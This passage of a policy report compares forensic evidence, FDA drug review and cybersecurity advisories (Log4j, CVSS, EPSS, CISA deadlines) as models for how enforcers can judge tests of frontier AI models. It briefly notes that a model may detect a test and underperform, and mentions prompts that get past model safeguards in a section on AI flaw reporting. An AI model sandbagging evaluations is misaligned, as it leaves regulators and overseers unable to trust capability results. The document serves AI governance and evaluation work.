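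The boundaries are arbitrary and vary between scales. The words can also sound milder than the numbers. The jury in T's case heard evidence with a ratio of 100 described as "moderate". *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It* (2012) explains that ratio using starting odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%, that T's shoes had made the marks. A juror who started with those odds should have moved to 10 to 1, or about 91%, after the evidence.

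People can read weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (2013), Martire, Kemp and colleagues gave mock jurors evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which should make a defendant look somewhat more guilty. Jurors who saw the number reacted that way, but those who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than before, according to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*. An evaluator who writes that a test gave "limited evidence" of a dangerous ability may therefore reassure an official who should have become slightly more worried.

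Thompson and Newman compared three ways of stating the strength of forensic evidence. They asked 541 American adults to judge a fictional sexual assault case, first with an inconclusive forensic test and then with an incriminating one. The second test involved either DNA or a shoe print, and the expert described the strength of the result with a likelihood ratio, a phrase such as "moderate support", or a random match probability, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen person or shoe would also match. The evidence had a likelihood ratio of 100 for some participants and 1 million for others.

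Before hearing the incriminating result, 3.6% of participants voted to convict. Afterwards, 24.1% did so when the evidence was DNA and 9.9% when it was a shoe print, although the expert had given both the same statistical strength. Making the evidence 10,000 times stronger made participants significantly more likely to convict when the expert gave a random match probability, but had no significant effect when the expert used a likelihood ratio or words. Many participants also agreed with fallacious statements about what the expert had said, and those mistakes were associated with differences in their votes.

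Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how lay people understand likelihood ratios and concluded that nobody yet knows the best way to present them. People usually give more weight to stronger evidence, but they may only be sorting it into "weak" and "strong", with the dividing line at a likelihood ratio somewhere between 100 and 450. None of the studies tested a phrase with the form of a likelihood ratio, such as "this result is much more probable if the model is dangerous than if it is safe".

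Describing the test's track record may work better. In an experiment with 738 people, *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* found that participants distinguished strong from weak evidence better when they learned about performance and error rates than when they saw a likelihood ratio. For the hypothetical AI test, an evaluator would write that it flagged 90 of 100 dangerous models and five of 100 safe ones. The evidence comes mostly from people playing jurors in short written exercises. Officials may do better because they can ask questions and learn from experience.

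### What carries over to AI

Ulery and colleagues could count mistakes because they knew whose finger had made each print. AI evaluators can partly imitate this with the reference models that Kaur recommends, which are known to have the ability and would give them a figure like the 90% in the hypothetical. The 5% is much harder to obtain because it requires models known to be safe. Small, old models are certainly too weak, but using them would be like testing fingerprint examiners on prints that look nothing alike, whereas the fingerprint researchers deliberately looked for close lookalikes.

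A dangerous ability is also a matter of degree, whereas two prints either come from the same finger or don't. Developers release only a few frontier models a year, so the sample would be small even if the correct answer were known for every model, and the error rate might not hold for the next generation. A model may also detect a test and underperform, while a fingerprint doesn't change when someone examines it. An enforcer should therefore be suspicious of any precise likelihood ratio for the claim that a model is "dangerous".

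Evaluators can calculate a ratio for a narrower claim about how often a model succeeds, because the mathematics of repeated attempts takes the place of an answer key. Take the outside evaluator's three successes in 20 attempts, and compare a true success rate of 15% with one of 1%:

(0.15³ × 0.85¹⁷) / (0.01³ × 0.99¹⁷) ≈ 250

On the European scale, this is "moderately strong support" for the higher rate. The developer's ten failures favour the lower rate by a ratio of about 4.6, or "weak support". If both tests used the same conditions and the attempts were independent, the combined ratio is about 55 in favour of the higher rate. An official with two apparently contradictory reports would then have one number that takes account of both.

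The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. If the developer's lawyers proposed a true rate of 5% instead of 1%, the same 30 attempts would favour 15% by a ratio of only 1.3, which counts on the scale as no support for either. A likelihood ratio can't be interpreted until the expert names both explanations, and an official can ask for them without knowing any statistics.

PCAST's distinction between a valid method and a valid application applies to AI evaluations with little change. The method's validity depends on whether success on a cyber range predicts success against a defended company. The setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy concerns one application of that method. Such errors could also occur on a more realistic range, and fixing them would not make a range more realistic.

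Forensic laboratories have also learned to control what their experts know. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, FBI examiners matched a fingerprint to an innocent man, and an international review partly blamed their tendency to confirm what they already suspected. PCAST wanted examiners to record their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's. People who grade a model's answers could similarly work without knowing which model produced them or whether its developer was under investigation.

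PCAST also thought an agency with no stake in the outcome should judge whether forensic methods work. It chose NIST and recommended that NIST have no regulatory responsibilities in the field. This supports keeping CAISI, which is part of NIST, separate from the bodies that fine developers. But CAISI designs some of the tests whose results an enforcer might use, so somebody else would have to measure how often those tests are wrong.

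## Drug regulation: agreeing beforehand what will count as proof

American drug law requires a company to show that a medicine works before selling it, whereas forensic examiners testified for decades before anyone measured how often they were wrong. The company and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually discuss what would count as proof before the main trial begins, when neither knows the result.

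### From trial plan to signed decision

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 looks mainly at safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 looks for early signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests whether it works in a larger group. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, advises companies to explain how they intend to prove effectiveness no later than a meeting at the end of phase 2. The company and the FDA discuss who will take part in the trial, what the comparison group will receive, and the endpoint, meaning the outcome the trial will measure. A company can also ask for a written agreement on the design, called a special protocol assessment. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can't withdraw from the agreement unless the company consents or a substantial scientific problem is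 found.

The company runs the trial, pays for it and sends in the results. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, an application must contain "full reports of investigations", so the company can't submit only the trials that went well. The FDA normally receives records for individual patients too, and its statisticians can rerun the company's analysis instead of trusting a summary.

Specialists in each field then write their own reviews. Doctors look at the benefits and side effects, statisticians check whether the data support the claimed effect, and others examine the animal studies and the manufacturing. A senior official weighs the reviews and signs the decision. When the FDA approves a new kind of drug, it must publish a summary that notes any disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. The summary lets a lawyer with no medical training see whether the statisticians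 objected and how officials responded.

Reviewers also fill in a benefit-risk table with the same layout for every drug. Its four rows cover the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. One column is for "evidence and uncertainties" and the other for "conclusions and reasons", which makes it easy to spot a conclusion with little evidence beside it.

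### The legal test

A company must provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works. The law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The evidence must be good enough for such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have the effect the company claims. This is much more demanding than the "substantial evidence" standard that courts apply when they review an agency's findings.

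A well-controlled trial separates the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. Researchers usually randomly assign patients to the drug or the comparison, conceal who gets which, and choose the endpoint and the analysis in advance. Even a well-designed trial may not count as proof if many patients drop out or guess which treatment they are on.

The company has the burden of proof. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can refuse a drug if there is no substantial evidence that it works, or if there is "insufficient information" to determine whether it is safe. The FDA therefore doesn't have to show that a drug is useless or dangerous to keep it off the market. It can also refuse a drug that works if the risks outweigh the benefits.

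Some trials would be unethical, such as one that exposed volunteers to a nerve agent to test an antidote. Under a regulation known as the Animal Rule, the FDA can accept animal studies, normally in more than one species, for products that protect against toxic biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances. AI evaluators have a similar problem with biological weapons, but they choose their own substitutes, such as a multiple-choice exam. No law on frontier AI specifies when a substitute is good enough.

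### One trial or two

The law refers to "investigations" in the plural, and for decades the FDA generally expected at least two successful trials. Since 1997 it has also been allowed to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as trials of similar drugs or a good understanding of how the drug acts on the disease. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner and the head of its biologics centre announced that one trial with such evidence would become the default (Prasad and Makary, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, 2026).

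The second trial protected against luck. At the usual significance level, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work, so 250 out of 10,000 useless drugs would pass one trial. Only about six would pass two trials (0.025² = 0.000625). Prasad and Makary argue that modern biology offers other ways to rule out luck, and that a second trial, which can cost $30 million to $150 million, is often unnecessary. They also point out that two badly designed trials can both be wrong.

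How much protection is lost depends on how many of the drugs companies test work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 do, and that a trial detects 90% of those. With one trial each, 90 working drugs pass along with 22 or 23 useless ones, so a fifth of the successes are false. With two trials each, 81 working drugs pass and fewer than one useless drug does. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, fewer than 3% of the successes would be false even with one trial each. The FDA applies the same reasoning in draft guidance issued in June, warning that the usual significance level may be too lenient for a single trial when there was little reason to expect the drug to work.

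Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. The agency could still ask for one if, for example, the first trial left out age groups that would use the drug. Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reports that former senior officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports criticism that the policy is inconsistent with recent rejections of drugs for lack of evidence.

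The policy may not last. The guidance was open for comment until 22 September, and both Prasad and Makary have left their posts. In December, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that the agency was about to change its acting commissioner again. The legal test has not changed.

When a company runs two trials, the FDA finds them more persuasive if they have different designs, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. Similarly, an outside evaluator of an AI model usually adds more by using different tools than by repeating the developer's test.

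### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

For a difficult decision, the FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside scientists and doctors, plus representatives of patients, the community and industry. The agency and the company normally submit separate briefing papers. The committee meets in public and usually votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow its advice. An FDA committee mostly answers the agency's questions, whereas the EU's Scientific Panel can raise an alert about an AI model on its own initiative.

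*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined FDA advisory committee meetings from 2008 to 2015. According to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, there were 759 meetings, of which 404 involved a vote and 376 were suitable for analysis. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of the 376 cases, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than its advisers. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided, but was not associated with media coverage or the advisers' conflicts of interest.

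A later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), seems to contradict this. It looked only at drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA's decisions matched 262 of 298 committee votes (88%). When the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more lenient. It approved 20 drugs that a committee had voted against and never approved five that a committee had supported.

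Most of the difference probably comes from how long the researchers followed each case. Zhang and colleagues stopped after a year, while Daval and colleagues continued until November 2022. One year after a negative vote, 88% of the drugs were still unapproved. By the end of the study, that share had fallen to 67% as the FDA approved more of them, often years later, when there may have been new evidence. The FDA rarely asked the committee to review a drug again.

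High agreement doesn't prove that the advisers changed the agency's mind. The advisers may have predicted what the agency was going to do anyway, or the agency may have framed its questions to get the answer it wanted. The FDA also consults its advisers less often than it used to, with 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

### Aducanumab

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, shows how the process can fail even at an agency full of specialists. Biogen began two large trials in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee concluded that they were unlikely to succeed. When the company analysed the data further, one trial appeared to show that the drug slowed patients' decline, but the other did not.

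Biogen and the FDA then formed a working group to study the results. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, 66 of them with no official record of their content. The FDA's statisticians took part at first, but were not invited again after they raised concerns about the analyses. One of them had concluded by September 2019 that the drug did not meet the substantial evidence standard.

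The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing paper for the advisory committee instead of the usual two. FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had drafted for its own section into the company's section. The statisticians first saw the paper two or three days before their comments were due. An internal FDA review later found that the paper had given the statisticians' view too little weight, and that a joint paper was inappropriate when the agency's own offices disagreed.

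In November 2020 the committee considered whether the one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

In April 2021 a senior council within the FDA also responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases. This route lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients but is not itself a benefit. The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June because it reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits in the brain that are typical of Alzheimer's disease.

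The head of the agency's drug centre explained the decision the same day (Cavazzoni, *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*). She acknowledged that the two trials conflicted and that the committee had not accepted the successful one as primary evidence. But she wrote that the drug had reduced plaque in every study that measured it, and that patients urgently needed treatments. The FDA had never asked the committee whether plaque was a good enough surrogate.

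Three committee members resigned, and one of them called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The FDA had approved the drug for anyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people in its early stages. It narrowed the label a month later. Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year and then halved it. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most older Americans, limited payment to patients in approved studies. The FDA had given Biogen until 2029 to finish a trial to confirm that the drug helped patients, but the company abandoned the drug and the trial in 2024.

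In 2022 lecanemab, a drug similar to aducanumab, slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people, but another similar drug, gantenerumab, failed in two trials. The plaque theory may therefore be right for some drugs, but the FDA didn't have those results in 2021. It had spent nine months considering whether aducanumab helped patients, then approved it on a different measure within weeks of its own experts' unfavourable response.

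The FDA encourages companies to talk to it early, so the number of meetings was less of a problem than their timing. In meetings before a trial, the two sides have to choose an endpoint without knowing which one will favour the drug. Biogen and the FDA held these meetings after the results were in.

### What an enforcer could borrow

An analysis plan fixed in advance would help an official who can't judge a test, because comparing a plan with a report takes no technical skill. For an AI evaluation, the plan would state the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. If a model's true success rate is 15%, a developer has about a 20% chance of seeing no successes in ten attempts. If the developer runs three batches of ten and reports only the worst-performing one, the chance of being able to report no successes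 rises to about 48%. An official whose copy of the plan listed 30 attempts would know to ask about the other 20.

Evaluators also need freedom to experiment, since they often discover what a model can do by trying new prompts and tools. A fixed plan needn't prevent this, because it matters only for claims that a model lacks an ability or succeeds at a certain rate. Evaluators could explore first, then commit to the best method they found and run the planned number of attempts.

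Putting the burden of proof on the developer would help even more. Today an enforcer who doubts a safety claim often has to show that it is wrong. Under a rule like the FDA's, ten failed attempts would count as insufficient information, and the developer would have to run more. Consumer law already works somewhat like this for advertised claims. For example, the FTC asked Workado for the evidence behind its 98% accuracy figure.

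Unlike a drug company, which has to prove that its product has an effect, an AI developer would have to prove that its model lacks a dangerous capability. No test can prove that completely, so the rule would need an achievable standard, such as enough failed attempts, using tools at least as good as a specified attacker's, to rule out a 1% success rate. The regulator would have to decide whether that standard was safe enough.

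Raw data is less useful to an office with no one to analyse it. Still, an official can require the developer to keep complete transcripts and hand them over on request, and can hire an expert if a dispute arises. The FDA's statisticians could object to the aducanumab analyses because they had more than Biogen's summary to work from.

A fixed summary table needs the least expertise. The table below adapts the FDA's layout to the example in which a developer recorded no successes in 10 attempts and an outside evaluator recorded three in 20. It assumes that both ran the model with its safeguards off.

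| Question | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| What harm could result? | The attack worked on a small simulated network with no defenders. Nobody knows how well this predicts attacks on real companies. | Poorly defended networks may be at risk. The test can't support an estimate of losses. |
| What can attackers do already? | Neither evaluator tested human experts or rival models. | It is unclear how much the model adds to the danger. |
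| What can the model do? | No successes in ten attempts, then three in 20 with different tools. The second result fits success rates from 3% to 38%. | The model can carry out the attack. Its success rate is uncertain. |
| Do the safeguards work? | Neither evaluator tested the version on sale. | No conclusion is possible without another test. |
| What would a restriction cost? | Some hospitals and banks use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Nobody has estimated the value of this. | The enforcer must weigh this cost and explain how it did so. |
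| Who disagrees? | The developer says the outside evaluator's tools were better than most attackers would have. | This may affect the estimate of risk, but not the finding that the attack is possible. |

The evaluator would fill in the evidence column. The enforcer would have to write some of the conclusions itself, particularly on the downsides of a restriction, which no capability test can measure. Two of the six conclusions are that nobody knows, and an official could easily miss both in a long report that described the successful attacks in detail.

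### Should AI models need a licence?

Drugs and AI differ most in what happens while the regulator is deciding. A company may not sell a new drug without approval, so the FDA can wait for better evidence. Developers generally need no licence to release an AI model, so the model usually stays on the market while an enforcer waits. If the developer has published the weights, the enforcer can't get them back.

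The FDA employs its own doctors and statisticians, while most agencies that enforce AI rules have to rely on outside experts. A drug stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but a developer can change an AI model or its tools within weeks, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

Supporters of licensing reply that legislators could change much of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body later that year. Such a body could hire specialists and charge developers for reviews, just as drug companies' fees fund much of the FDA's reviewing. Developers would have to submit their evidence to get a licence, so the regulator would depend less on their goodwill. The regulator could also require a new review whenever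 a model changed significantly.

Opponents of licensing say it would be too slow. The FDA aims to complete an ordinary review in about ten months, by which time a frontier model could be out of date. Security teams would also have to wait for a model that could find flaws in their systems, while attackers might use a foreign one. The FDA accepts a version of this argument for serious diseases, where it tolerates more uncertainty to avoid delaying a drug that works. The tests needn't take long, and several hundred attempts at a simulated attack would cost a tiny fraction of what a drug trial does. Most of the delay would come from reviewing the results and arguing about them, so a licensing law would need firm deadlines and enough staff to meet them.

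The other common objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A licensing body would deal repeatedly with a handful of developers who understood the models better than it did. Those developers might also welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, which is one reason critics distrusted Altman's proposal. The aducanumab case is a warning, because FDA staff worked so closely with Biogen that, by one reviewer's account, the company kept the minutes of their joint meetings. Separate briefing papers and a published record of dissent would make capture harder to hide, but the FDA already had rules and customs of this kind and didn't always follow them.

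A more modest law could require developers to file their test plans with a regulator before testing a model, without letting the regulator block its release. This would cause little delay and give officials fewer chances to grant favours. But a dangerous model would stay on the market until an enforcer could act under some other law. A developer might also run the test privately and file a plan only once it knew the result, so the regulator would need the right to see the logs of earlier runs.

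## Cybersecurity advisories: turning a flaw into a dated duty

Software companies, like AI developers, generally need no licence to release a product, so specialists often find serious flaws in software that people already use. Since the late 1990s, these specialists have developed a routine for telling everyone else what to fix and how soon. With this routine, an official may only need to know whether a company's systems had a flaw on a public list, and when the company fixed it.

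### One flaw, from private report to legal threat

Log4j is free software that records what other programs do. Volunteers maintain it, and developers had built it into millions of systems, according to a review published by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In late 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered that an attacker could make Log4j download and run harmful code by getting it to record a specially written line of text. On some systems, an attacker could do this by typing the line into a chat box.

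The engineer reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Log4j, so that the volunteers could fix it before attackers learned of it. The fix took two weeks, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The documents that followed were written for less and less technical readers.

| Date | Document | What it gave the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | Private report to Apache | Enough technical detail to write a fix |
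| 10 December | Public entry CVE-2021-44228 | One name for the flaw, and a severity score of 10 out of 10 |
| 10 December | Entry in CISA's list of exploited flaws | Confirmation that attackers were using it, and a deadline of 24 December for federal agencies |
| 17 December | Emergency directive from CISA | An earlier deadline, 23 December, for agencies' internet-facing systems |
| 22 December | Joint advisory from agencies in five countries | Instructions for finding and fixing affected systems |
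| 4 January 2022 | FTC warning | Notice that companies could face legal action |

A flaw's name comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly known flaw its own number. Its severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

In its January warning, the FTC (2022) told companies to fix Log4j to avoid legal action and harm to consumers. Bracewell's *FTC Warns Use of "Full Legal Authority"* quotes the warning on companies' "duty to take reasonable steps to mitigate known software vulnerabilities". The FTC's example was Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had left a known flaw unpatched and exposed the personal information of 147 million people. Equifax agreed to pay $700 million to settle with federal agencies and the states. The FTC alleged that Equifax's security team had ordered staff to install the patch within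 48 hours, but that nobody checked whether they had. An investigator could establish this from the order and the company's records without knowing how the flaw worked.

The Log4j warning set no date, and the December deadlines applied only to federal agencies, so the FTC would still have had to show that a particular company's delay was unreasonable. But the company could hardly argue that the flaw was harmless, that nobody knew about it or that no fix existed, because specialists had already settled those questions for everyone. By contrast, each developer accused of releasing a dangerous AI model can dispute the test from the beginning.

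Regulators who aren't specialists depend on specialists to keep advisories up to date. Apache's first fix for Log4j was incomplete, so a company that had promptly installed it was still vulnerable. The remaining flaw got its own CVE number and a severity score of 3.7 out of 10. Within days Apache raised the score to 9.0, because attackers could do more with the flaw than Apache had first thought.

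### Severity and likelihood

A CVSS score measures how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it. In version 3.1, which many published scores still use, an analyst answers eight questions. Four are about how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what access they need beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. Three are about damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. The last is whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component.

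Each answer has a fixed number. Log4j got the worst answer to every question, so its score for ease of attack was

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

The damage answers go into a separate formula, which gives about 6.0. Because the damage could spread, the analyst adds the two results and multiplies by 1.08 to get 10.7, which the system caps at 10. If an attacker had needed to be logged in to the machine already, the first 0.85 would have been 0.55, and the score would have fallen only to 9.3, even though far fewer people could have carried out the attack. Version 4, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a table based on expert rankings, but its basic score still doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

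The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which is trained on records of past attacks, estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains both systems, compared them in October 2023 on about 139,000 flaws, of which attackers used about 3,850 in the following month.

| Policy | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws this would cover | Share of the fixes that were for attacked flaws |
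|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

A security team using CVSS would have fixed about 80,000 flaws and missed about 700 that attackers used, while one using EPSS would have fixed fewer than 4,000 and missed about 1,400. EPSS saves a lot of work, but a company that relied on it alone would leave more than a third of the attacked flaws open.

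A third approach, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses a decision tree instead of a score. The answers to a few questions lead to an action. An official who has to defend a deadline can point to those answers, which is easier than explaining why a formula multiplies by 1.08.

### The American deadlines now

On 10 June 2026 CISA adopted a tree of this kind for federal agencies. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive, the deadline for fixing a flaw depends on four questions:

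- Can people reach the affected system from outside?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sorts the 16 possible combinations into five outcomes: fix the flaw within three days and check for intruders; fix it within three days; fix it within 14 days; fix it within 60 days; or fix it at the system's next major upgrade. The check matters because a fix rarely removes an attacker who is already inside (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). The directive also ended agencies' obligation to use CVSS to set priorities.

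CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE number, so an agency only has to work out whether outsiders can reach its own system. Flaws on the same list can therefore have different deadlines. When CISA added six flaws in August, agencies had three days to fix two of them and two weeks to fix the other four, according to Compliance Hub Wiki. One of the urgent flaws let an outsider take control of internet-facing equipment without logging in. One of the less urgent flaws was useful only to an attacker who already had access to the machine.

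Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for government use, will impose matching rules on its providers from the same day and revoke the certification of any that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on the company, as it does in drug regulation.

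Publishing a deadline doesn't ensure that people meet it, so someone still has to enforce it. Under the directive that created the list, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Mascellino quotes a security executive who doubts that CISA, after deep cuts to its budget and staff, can make sure agencies assess their risks properly. The list grew from 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*, to 1,590 by May 2026, according to the dashboard *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over*, cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws last year, and that the median time to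 patch rose from 32 to 43 days.

### Reporting in Europe, and the risk of a single registry

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

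A manufacturer must report an exploited flaw even if nobody has been harmed. This avoids much of the argument over whether an event was serious enough to report, which has complicated incident reporting under the AI Act. An enforcer mainly has to prove when the manufacturer learned of the exploitation.

Before the Act passed, security researchers objected that governments would collect details of unfixed flaws, which spies could use or thieves could steal. The Act lets the response team delay passing a report on for security reasons, but the team still receives it. The Log4j case gives the concern some basis. Insurance Journal wrote that, according to Chinese media, the government had punished Alibaba for not telling it about the flaw sooner, even though the engineer had followed the usual practice of telling the software's maintainers.

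The American system has a different weakness, since almost everything in it refers to a CVE number. On 15 April 2025 a leaked letter showed that US government funding for MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE programme, would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Existing numbers would have survived a shutdown, but new flaws might have had no common name, and without one, a duty to fix "listed" flaws would have been hard to apply.

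The scare encouraged Europeans to build alternatives, including an EU database and GCVE, a numbering system that doesn't depend on one central body. These alternatives make a total failure less likely, but they may not agree with each other. The ENISA list of exploited flaws shown on GCVE has 32 entries, a tiny fraction of the number on CISA's list. A law that relies on a registry should say which one counts and what replaces it if it stops operating.

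### The lattice results of November 2026

The routine for software flaws depends on specialists agreeing fairly quickly on what a flaw means. A recent discovery in cryptography was much harder to interpret. NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards protect data against future quantum computers by hiding secrets in high-dimensional grids called lattices. An unreleased Claude model found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the mathematical problems behind these standards.

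Anthropic sent the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards.

The review group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations (a 302-digit number) against even the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and are still far from feasible. A lay reader of the mathematics could easily have concluded that the new attack was practical. For lattices with a fixed number of components, its number of steps grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each component. Both standards use n = 256. With logarithms to base 2, this gives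 256^8, or 2^64 steps, which large conventional computers can already perform. But the expression leaves out a multiplier in the exponent, which makes an enormous difference at this size.

Other writers then explained the result to people with different decisions to make. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) is for engineers. NIST (2026) gave its official position on 3 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes guidance that the National Security Agency (NSA) had issued that week.

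| Document | Main readers | What it told them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's papers and announcement | Researchers and the public | The proofs; no practical effect today, but less long-term confidence in this type of lattice |
| Review group's assessment | Standards bodies, security teams and AI developers | The attack's cost; that it will probably improve; advice to keep adopting the standards at their highest security levels and to develop alternatives |
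| Ryan's questions and answers | Engineers | That the standards are not broken, and what to do with a system that uses them |
| NIST's statement | All organisations | That NIST remains confident in its standards, and that organisations should adopt them faster |
| NSA's guidance | Operators of classified and military networks | Which older encryption methods to find and remove |

Anthropic's lower confidence and NIST's continued confidence are compatible, because Anthropic was talking about the long term and NIST about the standards as they are now. But an official who read only Anthropic's announcement might have delayed adopting the standards. The review group specifically advised against delay, because the older systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break. NIST's statement alone would have led the official to the right decision, but it left out that experts expect the attack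 to improve.

The timing also caused confusion. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the announcement referred to Anthropic's lattice results. Britain's cybersecurity agency has since said that it did not, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). For two days, readers could reasonably have thought the warning was about Anthropic's paper, which posed no danger to encryption in use. A shared identifier like a CVE number would have prevented this.

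An executive order from June already required federal agencies to move their most important systems to the new standards by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for digital signatures, and to finish by 2035. NIST will disallow the vulnerable older methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The new attack changed none of these dates, and an inspector can check whether an agency has met them without understanding lattices.

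### Flaw reports for AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal to bring this routine to AI. Outside testers would use a standard form to identify the model, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and estimate how serious and common it is. Developers would accept reports on all kinds of flaws, including safety problems and security holes, and promise not to sue testers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer affected, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

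The date of such a report might be its most valuable part for an enforcer. If a developer received a report that its model had carried out an attack three times, and a month later was still writing that the model "cannot" do so, a lawyer could build much of the case against the developer from those two dates, as with Equifax.

The proposal fits best where someone can reproduce a flaw and the developer can fix it. The CVE system already covers ordinary software around AI models. In May 2026, for example, CISA's list included a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to different models. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to record. The same prompt may work once and then fail, so a report needs to include the number of attempts as well as the prompt. These flaws also have no equivalent of EPSS, which can make predictions only because security companies record attacks on thousands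 of software flaws. Usually only the developer sees how people misuse a hosted model, and nobody may see how they misuse one they run on their own computers.

Existing AI registries lack specialists to settle what an entry means, so their entries can mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had helped its researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classed this as a "hazard" and cited a credible risk that AI and quantum computers could together break Bitcoin's cryptography, although Bitcoin doesn't use HAWK. The entry is useful for tracking AI news, but an enforcer couldn't base a duty on it because it names no one who must act and sets no deadline.

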